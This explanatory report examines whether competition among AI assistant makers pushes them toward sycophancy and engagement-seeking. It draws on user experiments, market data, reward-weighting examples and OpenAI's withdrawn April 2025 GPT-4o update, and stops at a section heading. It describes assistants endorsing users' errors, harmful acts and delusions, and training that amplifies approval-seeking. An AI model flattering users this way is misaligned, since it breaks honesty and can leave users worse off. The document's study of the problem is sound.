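# Whether competition among AI assistant providers rewards sycophancy and engagement-seeking

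## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

The companies that make AI assistants, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), compete for many of the same users, and users often like to hear that they are right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which summarizes how OpenAI came to withdraw an overly agreeable ChatGPT update, says companies have a commercial reason to build flattering chatbots because they want products that people enjoy, and people enjoy agreeable chatbots. A stronger claim is that competition pushes each company to build assistants that flatter users and keep them talking, in ways that harm those users.

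### Sycophancy and engagement-seeking

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. It can mean agreeing with a factual error. When asked neutrally how mountains form, an assistant might explain that both volcanoes and colliding plates of the Earth's crust build them, but when a user asks it to confirm that volcanoes alone build mountains, it says the user is right. An assistant can also be sycophantic without saying anything strictly false. If a user plans to quit her job and put her savings into a shop with no obvious customers, the assistant might call the plan visionary and praise her courage but leave out the doubts she needed to hear.

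Researchers can measure the mountain case fairly exactly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses three quantities: the user's claim *c*, the model's response *y* and the correct answer *y\**. Agreement is sycophantic when *y* = *c* but *c* differs from *y\**, and genuine when all three match. The paper counts a case only if the model answers a neutral prompt correctly, to exclude errors that come from ignorance rather than sycophancy. It treats direct praise of the user as a separate behaviour.

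The shop has no *y\**, so the rule does not apply to it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a wider test of whether support for the user has displaced the assistant's independent judgement, which does not depend on factual error. Warmth, politeness and empathy do not count against an assistant on their own. It can acknowledge the shopkeeper's excitement and still ask her who will buy. OpenAI draws a similar line in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. As Georgetown Law quotes it, the facts in an answer should not change with the way the user phrases the question, and a user who asks for a critique should get constructive feedback.

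Much of the literature uses a narrower definition. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces a popular one to Sharma and colleagues, in which sycophancy means giving responses that match the user's beliefs over true ones. An assistant could pass every test built on that definition and still applaud the shop. Studies of sycophancy therefore do not all measure the same thing, and one kind could fall while another rises.

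Engagement-seeking is design or training that aims to make people use an assistant more often or for longer, whether or not they benefit. It doesn't require flattery, since an assistant can prolong a conversation by giving frank, accurate answers and ending each with a question. Flattery can also shorten a conversation, as when a shopkeeper hears that her plan is splendid and closes the app. The two may reinforce each other, because praise can bring people back, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

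By this definition, engagement-seeking depends on the company's aim, which outsiders seldom see. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents introduced in September 2026, watch a user's email and calendar and flag changes without a prompt, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Someone whose dot alerts her five times a day uses ChatGPT more than before, and she may be glad of it. We therefore can't tell from rising use whether a company sought engagement at her expense.

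### How companies build and update an assistant

Developers first pre-train a model to predict text. At this stage it can continue almost any passage but has no consistent manner. Post-training then gives it the manner and habits of an assistant, and developers rely heavily on reward signals to do this. A reward signal is a score for a response that makes similar responses more or less likely in future. The score may come from paid raters, automatic checks or another model trained to imitate human judgements.

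Some scores come from users through approval signals, which are reward signals based on what users say they like, such as clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post about its withdrawn April 2025 update, OpenAI confirmed that it trains on such clicks and conceded that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. In Axios' *AI sycophancy*, Caleb Sponheim of the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group warned that a model will do whatever raises its reward, so everything depends on what people choose to reward. If raters and users score agreeable answers a little higher, training makes agreeable answers more common, even if nobody at the company wanted flattery.

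The developers then test the new version with automatic evaluations and have staff try it by hand. Next, they may run an A/B test, a trial in which some users receive the new version and the rest keep the old one. The company can compare the two groups' thumbs-up rates and their retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, such as a day or a week. A trial of a week or two can show whether users return, but it is too short to show whether they followed bad advice and regretted it months later.

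If the company is satisfied with the results, it releases the version to everyone, collects new signals and begins the next update. It can also change an assistant's manner without any training by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Sycophancy can therefore be introduced or removed at several points, and the people who make the final decision to release a version have both the usage figures and the testers' impressions.

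### Who competes, and on what

ChatGPT, the largest assistant, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users by early December 2026, Mediasat reported. The second figure combines individual subscribers with business seats, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Roughly one weekly user in twelve pays, so a rival cannot win over the other eleven by charging less.

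Google announced in August that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users. 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, warns against comparing that figure with ChatGPT's weekly total, because a monthly count includes anyone who opened the app once. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, without separating individuals from businesses. Meta entered more recently with Muse, a personal agent. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Meta has a large audience to offer it to, since an average of 3.64 billion people use its apps, including Facebook and WhatsApp, each day.

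Market shares have changed quickly. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that ChatGPT's share of the assistant app market had fallen below half for the first time this year. For web traffic, which leaves out phone apps, 林 cites Similarweb figures that put ChatGPT at 55.7% in October, Gemini at 24.2% and Claude at 11.5%. A year earlier, Gemini had 13.6% and Claude 2.3%. Over the same year, however, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 800 million to 1.2 billion, according to a table IT之家 compiled from OpenAI's statements, so its rivals' gains in share did not mean that ChatGPT was shrinking. Many of the new users may never have used an assistant before, and people can use more than one.

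AI makers compete partly on model quality, and the lead changes often. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, none of the paid offerings from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead for long, and over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The makers also compete on distribution. Google builds Gemini into its search engine, its Chrome browser and Android phones, so people come across it without looking for it. Meta does not plan to charge all Muse users for now because it wants the service to grow quickly, according to Finance.ua's *Meta хочет объединить миллиарды ИИ-агентов Muse в одну сеть* (2026). Even Anthropic, which earns most of its money from customers who pay by usage, has a reason to please individuals. Its share prospectus called them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" for sales to their employers,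 according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

The makers also compete on their assistants' manner, the part of the competition most directly related to flattery. OpenAI, for example, intended its April 2025 update to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive. Competition on preference leaderboards and among companion apps adds to the pressure. Preference leaderboards publicly rank models using votes between two anonymous answers to the same prompt, and companion apps are chatbots sold as a friend, partner or character to talk to.

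### The five links

The claim is a chain, and it needs every one of these statements:

1. Users prefer the more flattering answer, or the more flattering assistant, when they choose.
2. The signals that companies collect record this preference.
3. Training and release decisions follow those signals.
4. A provider that abstains from flattery loses users to providers that do not.
5. Users end up worse off.

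The claim requires all five statements to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They are probably not independent, since a strong taste for flattery among users would make several of them more likely, so the true figure could be much higher. Even so, a persuasive experiment on one statement would leave the others unproven.

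Users' preferences depend on when and how they are asked. Julia Freeland Fisher, who directs education research at the Clayton Christensen Institute, told Axios that AI makers are responding to real demand, because people who feel constantly at risk of judgement online welcome some reassurance from a bot. Yet users also complained loudly when ChatGPT's compliments became absurd in April 2025. People may enjoy flattery only when they don't notice it. A preference between two answers may also not carry over to the choice of which assistant to use each day, since speed, habit and accuracy also matter.

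Whether the signals pick up a taste for flattery depends partly on what the company counts. Thumbs-up ratings are given at the moment of reading, by the minority of users who click. Retention covers all users but doesn't separate their reasons for coming back, which range from a flattering tone to a good answer about tax. The best-known measurement comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed about 15,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. *PARROT* (2025) summarises their result as an increase of about 6% in an answer's chance of being chosen when it matched the user's beliefs. That is a small effect on any one answer, but training applies it across a great many.

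Companies don't have to follow their signals. They can weight them, offset them with other rewards or overrule them. In April 2025, OpenAI followed its signals and then overruled them within a few days. Its proposed remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would weaken this link if the company did so. Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details that would let outsiders check.

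Rivals enter the argument only at the step where a candid assistant loses users. That step requires people to notice a difference in candour between assistants, dislike the candid one and be able to leave easily. Leaving is harder when a phone comes with Gemini already on it, or when an assistant remembers a user's past conversations. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warned investors its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. This is a similar argument, but it concerns the capability of models, so it isn't evidence that candour drives customers away.

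The claim is that providers exploit users, meaning that they profit from a customer's predictable mistake or weakness and leave the customer worse off than a fair alternative would. Popularity alone doesn't show this, because a compliment that pleases and changes nothing is ordinary good service. The shopkeeper who loses her savings is an example of exploitation if a franker assistant would have stopped her. Sycophancy can do more harm on some subjects than on others, and Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that over the past year users had begun to bring it questions about health and finance, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In a passage of its prospectus quoted by The New Republic, Anthropic concedes that nobody yet fully understands how regular use affects mental health and social behaviour.

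### Profit without rivals

Competition is to blame only if competing providers flatter users more than a single provider would. A company with no rivals also gains when people use its product more, and it too could train on thumbs-up clicks. Establishing every step in the chain except the loss of users would therefore show nothing about competition.

Some invented numbers make the difference visible. Suppose a single seller could win 2 million new users with a more flattering assistant, but complaints, lawsuits and lost trust would cost it as much as 3 million users are worth. It stays candid. Now let two firms, A and B, split the same market. Each would bear half the cost, 1.5 million, and win 1 million newcomers by flattering. If only one of them flatters, it also draws 5 million users away from the other. Firm A's result, in millions of users' worth of profit, is then:

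| | B stays candid | B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| A stays candid | 0 | −5 |
| A flatters | +4.5 | −0.5 |

A does better by flattering whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both flatter, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. In this market, competition leads to flattery that a single seller would have avoided.

The result depends on the 5 million users who switch choosing the flattering firm. If they left it for the candid firm instead, A would lose 5.5 million by flattering alone and gain 5 million by staying candid while B flattered. Neither firm would flatter, and competition would protect users. If the original switching pattern held but the single seller's cost fell from 3 million to 1 million, that seller would flatter even without a rival, so widespread flattery in a market would not show that competition caused it. Competition can also weaken the incentive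 to flatter through prices. If it reduces what a firm earns per user, each user whom flattery attracts is worth less.

An investigator therefore most needs to know the direction and size of that switching, which can't be inferred from a company's conduct alone. OpenAI's April 2025 update is consistent with either explanation. OpenAI attributed the update's sycophancy to putting too much weight on short-term feedback, a mistake that a monopolist with the same feedback buttons could have made.

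## Whether users prefer flattering assistants, and whether flattery harms them

Flattery wins a company users only if people prefer it to candour, and it exploits them only if it leaves them worse off. Researchers have tested both points with assistants set up to flatter more or less. Two teams with two members in common found that people preferred the flattering assistant, and that it left them less willing to make up after a quarrel or less satisfied with the people around them. Two economists found that, for decisions about money, work and policy, extra flattery made an assistant slightly less popular, and an assistant with the usual amount of flattery still improved people's choices. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared flattery with different things.

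### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models included GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew, and versions of Gemini and Claude. The researchers gave them 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which the forum had blamed the poster.

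For the advice requests and the harmful statements, they used another model to sort the answers into those that endorsed the action, those that did not, and those that took no clear side. They left out the unclear answers and calculated:

endorsement rate = endorsing answers ÷ (endorsing answers + non-endorsing answers)

Human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of the general requests, and the models did so 48% more. The paper's headline is that AI affirms users' actions 49% more often than humans do. Both figures appear to be differences in percentage points, because the paper's chart plots each model's distance from the human rate. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the forum posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

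The gap is large, but the method probably exaggerates it on the forum posts. The researchers chose only posts that humans had not endorsed, so any mistake a model made could only count as siding with the user. The models also had to answer these posts with a verdict and no advice, according to an earlier version of the paper, a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). On the general requests, many answers took no clear side, so the median model's rate is based on only 885 of 3,027 answers. The models still sided with users more often than humans did when the researchers counted the unclear answers in other ways. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced.

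### What people choose

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people like this behaviour in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an assistant for eight turns.

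The researchers built both assistants in the live chat from GPT-4o. They instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In a separate check, the approving assistant endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

People in the live chat rated the approving assistant's answers 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. They also rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to use it again for similar questions, an increase of 13%. The imagined quarrels produced similar results, with quality ratings 0.64 and 0.90 points higher. Participants also trusted the approving assistant's competence and honesty 6% to 9% more in the live chat and in the experiment that varied the tone of the reply. These advantages are fairly modest, given that the other assistant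 was instructed to find the user morally unacceptable.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used a milder alternative, a neutral assistant that presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-4o tends to validate users even when not told to, so a second step removed the validating language from its answers. They also made a challenging assistant that questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

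In one of their experiments, 500 people described a personal situation on which they wanted advice. They discussed it for three turns with each of three assistants, without knowing which was which, and then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. The flattering assistant won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third it would have won if people had picked at random. The margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way, so the true share could be barely more than half. About 45% still preferred an assistant that didn't flatter them, which is a lot of potential customers for a candid rival.

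People who chose the flattering assistant tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. Some people therefore seem to want an adviser and others a sympathetic listener, and the same person may want each at different times.

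Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested what happens when an assistant flatters more than usual. They gave 1,510 people in the United States ten decisions each from a pool of 30, including how to invest a sum of money, how much to share with a stranger, what a taxpayer owed and whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Each person first said which way they were leaning. A random draw then determined whether they decided alone, after talking to an ordinary assistant, or after talking to a more sycophantic one. The assistants had the same instructions except for one extra sentence telling the more sycophantic one to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

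Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the view the person already leaned toward, which was fairly typical of the 54 other models the economists checked. The share was 77% for the more sycophantic version.

After each conversation, participants rated the assistant and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. The researchers honored this choice for a random 1% of participants, so everyone had some reason to answer honestly. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference could be due to chance.

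These effects are small. Conlon and Schwardmann ran half of the conversations on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2, again without telling participants. People were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again, nearly four times the difference that flattery made. In decisions of this kind, a company would have gained more by improving its model than by changing how much the model flattered users.

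### What flattery does to judgement and relationships

People may like flattery without being harmed by it. Cheng and colleagues tested for harm by asking participants how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In the live chat, people who had talked to the approving assistant rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on the seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points (about 10%) less willing to take these steps. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where willingness fell by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one.

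Changing the reply's tone or its stated source did little to reduce these effects. A warm, chatty reply changed people's minds no more than a neutral, machine-like one. Participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated it more highly, but it influenced them no more than the same reply labeled as AI. Reminding users with a label that they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them.

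However, these experiments can't show how much of the effect came from the flattery, because the comparison assistant was hostile. The gap between the two groups would look the same whether approval had made people stubborn or condemnation had made them contrite. The forum had blamed the person in the imagined quarrels, but nobody outside the conversation had judged who was at fault in the live chat, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground. Persuading them to apologise would not obviously help them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as quiet approval.

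In an additional experiment that bears on this problem, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either the flattering assistant or the neutral one. After a single conversation, the flattered group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did and considered that person's perspective just as much. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that condemnation accounts for part of that result.

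Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattering assistants can also harm how people feel about their friends and family. They first asked 228 people what support they wanted from an AI system or from someone close to them. People wanted understanding and recognition mainly from those close to them, but wanted practical information equally from both. The researchers then had 391 people discuss a personal situation with one of the assistants. The flattering assistant gave people more understanding and recognition than the neutral one, but no more information.

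Flattery seems to affect what people expect from their next conversation. In an experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to a flattering assistant expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through, a difference of 0.26. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

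In the longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to a group with no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do some harm. By the end, people with the flattering assistant felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral assistant. People in the flattering group were also nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for advice as someone close to them. Their satisfaction with their real social lives averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

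The loss in social satisfaction was small. The flattered participants spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, were no less humble about their own opinions, and had no worse emotional well-being. The researchers had also classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than one of their main tests, so the finding needs repeating. The conversations could still have done harm later, since people with the flattering assistant reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was more self-centred than the other assistants' advice.

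Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found a benefit. They measured polarisation, by which they mean the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. Without an assistant, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations. After a chat with the ordinary assistant, people who had leaned towards a higher number chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than they otherwise would have, and people who had leaned towards a lower number chose 0.103 higher. The change in the gap was therefore:

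−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The ordinary assistant closed about a fifth of the gap, even though most of its arguments favoured what people already thought. In the task about sharing money, for example, someone inclined to send a stranger little might send somewhat more after the chat. The effect appeared in many kinds of decision and was statistically detectable in 10 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, the one about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed any sign of the opposite effect. The overall effect shrinks to about 0.13 standard deviations when the economists use people's confidence instead of their choices in the three yes-or-no tasks.

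Moving towards the middle isn't necessarily an improvement, so the better evidence of a benefit comes from tasks with a correct answer, where people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant helped by mentioning things people had overlooked. Somebody inclined to invest heavily probably knows the arguments for it, so even one good argument against it may change their mind. Of the 249 experts the economists surveyed, 82% had instead predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push people further in the direction they were leaning.

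The more sycophantic assistant lost most of this benefit. People who talked to it ended up about as far apart as people who had talked to no assistant. On tasks with a correct answer, it also appeared to reduce errors less than the ordinary version did, while making people more certain of their answers. Its users lost little or nothing compared with having no assistant, but they missed a helpful correction that the ordinary assistant would have given them. The earlier definition of exploitation covers the loss relative to the ordinary assistant, because it compares the customer's position with a fair alternative.

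Across Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the more one-sided the arguments were, the less the ordinary assistant drew people back from their initial leanings. A less flattering assistant might therefore have helped people more, but the study did not test one. Its result shows that ordinary assistants are better than nothing for these decisions, but not that their sycophancy is harmless.

### Why the results differ

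The comparisons explain much of the disagreement about what people prefer:

| Experiments | What people compared | Subject | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An approving assistant and a condemning one | Quarrels with other people | The approving assistant |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A flattering assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one | Personal situations | The flattering assistant, by a small majority |
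| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary assistant and a more sycophantic one | Money, work and policy decisions | The ordinary assistant, very slightly |

A person could easily prefer approval to condemnation and sympathy to neutrality, and still find an assistant tiresome when it agrees with everything. The three results are compatible because they come from different parts of the range between hostility and gushing praise.

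The topics differ as well. A quarrel with a sister involves a person's picture of herself, unlike an estimate of a stranger's tax bill, so she values being told that she was right. An assistant also has less to offer in a quarrel, because it hears only one side. It can't bring up facts the user left out, but it can point out a risk she overlooked in an investment decision. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage where a person's identity or ego is at stake. They found no difference between their moral and non-moral tasks, but their moral tasks were mostly about small sums of money and strangers. Participants were also less keen to talk to an assistant about moral tasks than about tasks with a correct answer.

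How a study measures preference also matters, because people often don't do what they say they will. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return to the assistant, but did not observe whether anyone did. The apologies people wrote in their letters during the study are closer to real behaviour, but they don't show whether anyone made up with the other person afterwards. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants chose between assistants after only a few minutes with each. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants' choices had a small chance of taking effect, but only for one more short chat within a paid study. Conlon and Schwardmann also paid a bonus to participants whose conversations were engaged and on topic, so people may have weighed the arguments more carefully than they would on a phone at home.

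There is less evidence about what people do in ordinary use. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions that develop in conversations with chatbots, cites an analysis of chat logs by Moore and colleagues, which it says found that conversations tended to continue when the chatbot endorsed a user's delusions or told them that they had some grand significance. The logs record behaviour rather than survey answers, but the finding is only a correlation. Someone deep in a delusion may both write for longer and draw more endorsement from the chatbot. Users with delusions are also a poor guide to how most people choose an assistant. AI companies have much better data, including the A/B tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-4o, but they publish little of it.

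The evidence also covers only short periods. Cheng and colleagues studied single conversations, Conlon and Schwardmann a session of about an hour, and Ibrahim and colleagues three weeks. A business owner who follows bad advice might trust the assistant less once the advice fails, or she might never connect the failure with the advice. The three-week experiment gives only limited evidence about whether flattery loses its appeal. People felt increasingly well understood by the flattering assistant over time, but their other ratings of the conversations stayed level or fell slightly. The assistant kept no memory between conversations, and one that remembers its users might become more appealing over time.

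### Whether people have a preferred level of flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as they like. Economists call this a bliss point, which is the amount of something that a person would choose if it cost nothing, with either more or less being worse. A simple formula expresses the idea. Let *s* be the amount of flattery and let an assistant's appeal be:

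appeal = *bs* − ½*cs*²

Here *b* is the pleasure that the first bit of flattery gives, and *c* is how quickly extra flattery becomes irritating or deprives the user of useful advice. The appeal is greatest at *s* = *b*/*c*, so a company attracts users by moving toward that level, whether that means flattering more or less.

A bliss point limits how far competition can push companies, because they have no reason to go past the level of flattery users prefer. But that level may not be the best one for users. Conlon and Schwardmann found little conflict between preference and benefit when they compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one, since people liked the sycophantic one slightly less and also got less out of it. Ibrahim and colleagues did find a conflict, since people preferred a flattering assistant to a neutral one but became a little less satisfied with their social lives.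 If both results are right, the risk of exploitation is greatest below the preferred level, where more flattery still wins users.

The two experiments are consistent with user preference rising and then falling as flattery increases, but they don't establish that pattern, because the rise comes from personal dilemmas and the fall from economic decisions. People may want as much flattery as possible when they discuss their private lives and very little when they make economic decisions. If so, no single level of flattery would be preferred in both settings, and companion apps, which deal almost entirely with private life, could keep gaining by flattering more.

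The fall is also very small, at 1.5 percentage points of repeat demand for the more sycophantic assistant. Given the size of the experiment, the true figure could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 3 points to no loss. The data therefore rule out more than a small gain from extra flattery in these decisions, but they fit demand levelling off about as well as they fit demand falling.

It is also unclear whether people were reacting to the flattery. The extra instruction made the assistant more complimentary but also changed which arguments the assistant raised, so people heard fewer objections to their own view. Their ratings of the assistant fell more for usefulness than for enjoyment, which suggests that the lack of objections may have bothered them more than the compliments did. A company could exploit that difference by having its assistant add praise without changing the substance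 of its advice.

Other research suggests that the kind of flattery matters as well as the amount. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* separates sycophancy into several facets. People had better impressions of an assistant when it scored higher on excitement, but not when it scored higher on obsequiousness (fawning). An assistant could therefore become more enthusiastic without people finding it servile. A single number for flattery, such as *s* in the formula, would not distinguish between these facets.

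People also distinguish deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human votes between pairs of AI answers. The winning answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where the user was right. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a preference for accurate answers that happen to agree with the user. This weakens the argument that training on such votes must teach a model to flatter, but doesn't refute it, because voters still rewarded undeserved agreement in some parts of the data.

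A better test would ask the same people about the same kind of subject, varying the flattery across at least four levels and leaving the advice otherwise unchanged. It would let them keep their chosen assistant for a few months and record whether they went on using it. None of the three research teams has run such a test. It would also have to report individual differences, since a peak in the average preference could conceal one group that wants constant reassurance and another that wants none. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, a little over half chose flattery and the rest chose something else, which makes such a split quite likely.

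### What people do when they notice

The researchers in these experiments didn't tell participants that one assistant was built to flatter, but in daily life some people work it out. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The researchers searched for 73 words related to sycophancy so that they would also find users who didn't know the term.

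Some users detected ChatGPT's flattery by testing it. One deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others asked the same question in opposite ways and got opposite answers, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise. A candid company would need potential customers to compare assistants this way, but doing so takes effort, and people who are happy with the praise have little reason to try.

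Many users responded to the flattery by writing standing instructions that told ChatGPT to challenge them. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the discussion concerned such instructions. Some users learned to skip past the compliments to the answer. Others moved to a rival, including one who preferred Grok, xAI's assistant, after it told him that a joke was rude. A few stopped discussing personal matters with AI. One user abandoned a project after realising that much of his confidence in it had come from ChatGPT's praise. Both the flattery and its discovery harmed him, since he no longer knew which of his ideas were any good.

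The market can therefore punish flattery, but it also rewards it. About 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and about 10% expressed positive ones. Some people who were lonely or recovering from trauma or abuse said ChatGPT's validation had helped them, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Users also complained when ChatGPT became cold. A company that made its assistant less warm to reduce sycophancy could lose these people, even if its assistant's advice improved.

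These percentages are rough because Noshin and colleagues estimated them from word lists, which can't reliably recognise sarcasm or tell which of several things a comment is praising. The forum is also a poor sample of ChatGPT's users. People annoyed enough to switch may announce it there, while people who stay because they enjoy the compliments may not know there is anything to discuss. Noshin and colleagues did not count how many users left for a rival or how many came back.

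## How training on user approval made GPT-4o sycophantic

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The company explained what happened in two posts, and two New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 of its current and former employees. These accounts make the episode the clearest public case of approval that users gave through feedback buttons changing how an assistant behaves. The accounts disagree on some points, and none says how large the effect was.

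### How several reward signals become one score

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. It has to decide how much weight to give each signal.

A simple way to combine two signals is a weighted sum. Let *M* be an answer's score on the main signal, *A* its score on the approval signal, and *w* the share of the total weight that approval receives:

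combined reward = (1 − *w*) × *M* + *w* × *A*

OpenAI has not published its own formula or weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a user has made a mistake, and the model can either correct her or agree with her. Users quite like the correction, but they like the agreement more:

| Answer | Main signal | Approval signal | Combined, 20% on approval | Combined, 60% on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
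| Corrective | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Agreeable | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

With 20% of the weight on approval, training makes the correction more common. With 60%, it makes agreement more common, although neither the answers nor the users have changed. The two answers tie when

0.70 − 0.10*w* = 0.50 + 0.35*w*

which gives *w* = 0.20 ÷ 0.45, or about 44%.

With a threshold like this, several changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. For example, a company might add three new signals that each take 20% of the weight away from the main signal and score the two answers just as the approval signal does. With one of them, the correction leads by 0.68 to 0.57, and with two it still leads by 0.66 to 0.64. With all three, it loses by 0.64 to 0.71. Engineers who tested each new signal separately would have seen the correction win by 0.11 every time.

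How far the model's behaviour then moves depends on how hard the training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat training as a trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the original model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on human judgements.) The best solution to that trade-off multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With only two possible answers, this becomes:

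new odds of agreeing = old odds × *e*^(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting))

Suppose the original model agrees with the mistaken user 30% of the time and β is 10. With 60% of the weight on approval, the agreeable answer's reward is 0.07 higher, which roughly doubles the odds of agreement, so the model agrees 46% of the time. With 20% on approval, the same amount of training cuts agreement to about 12%. If β rises to 30, the model trained with 60% on approval agrees 78% of the time, so a small difference in reward can produce a large change in behaviour.

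A real model can write many different agreeable and corrective answers, so Shapira and colleagues compare the average scores of the two groups. With light training, sycophancy rises if agreeable answers score higher on average than corrective ones. Strong training favours the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeable answers with exceptional scores can raise sycophancy even if corrective answers score higher on average. The change is small when the original model almost always corrects the user, because training has few agreeable answers to reinforce.

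The analysis assumes an ideal training process that real methods only approximate. But it shows that training amplifies a bias towards agreement already in the reward, so the bias has to come from the people or programs that supply the scores.

### From version HH to the rollback

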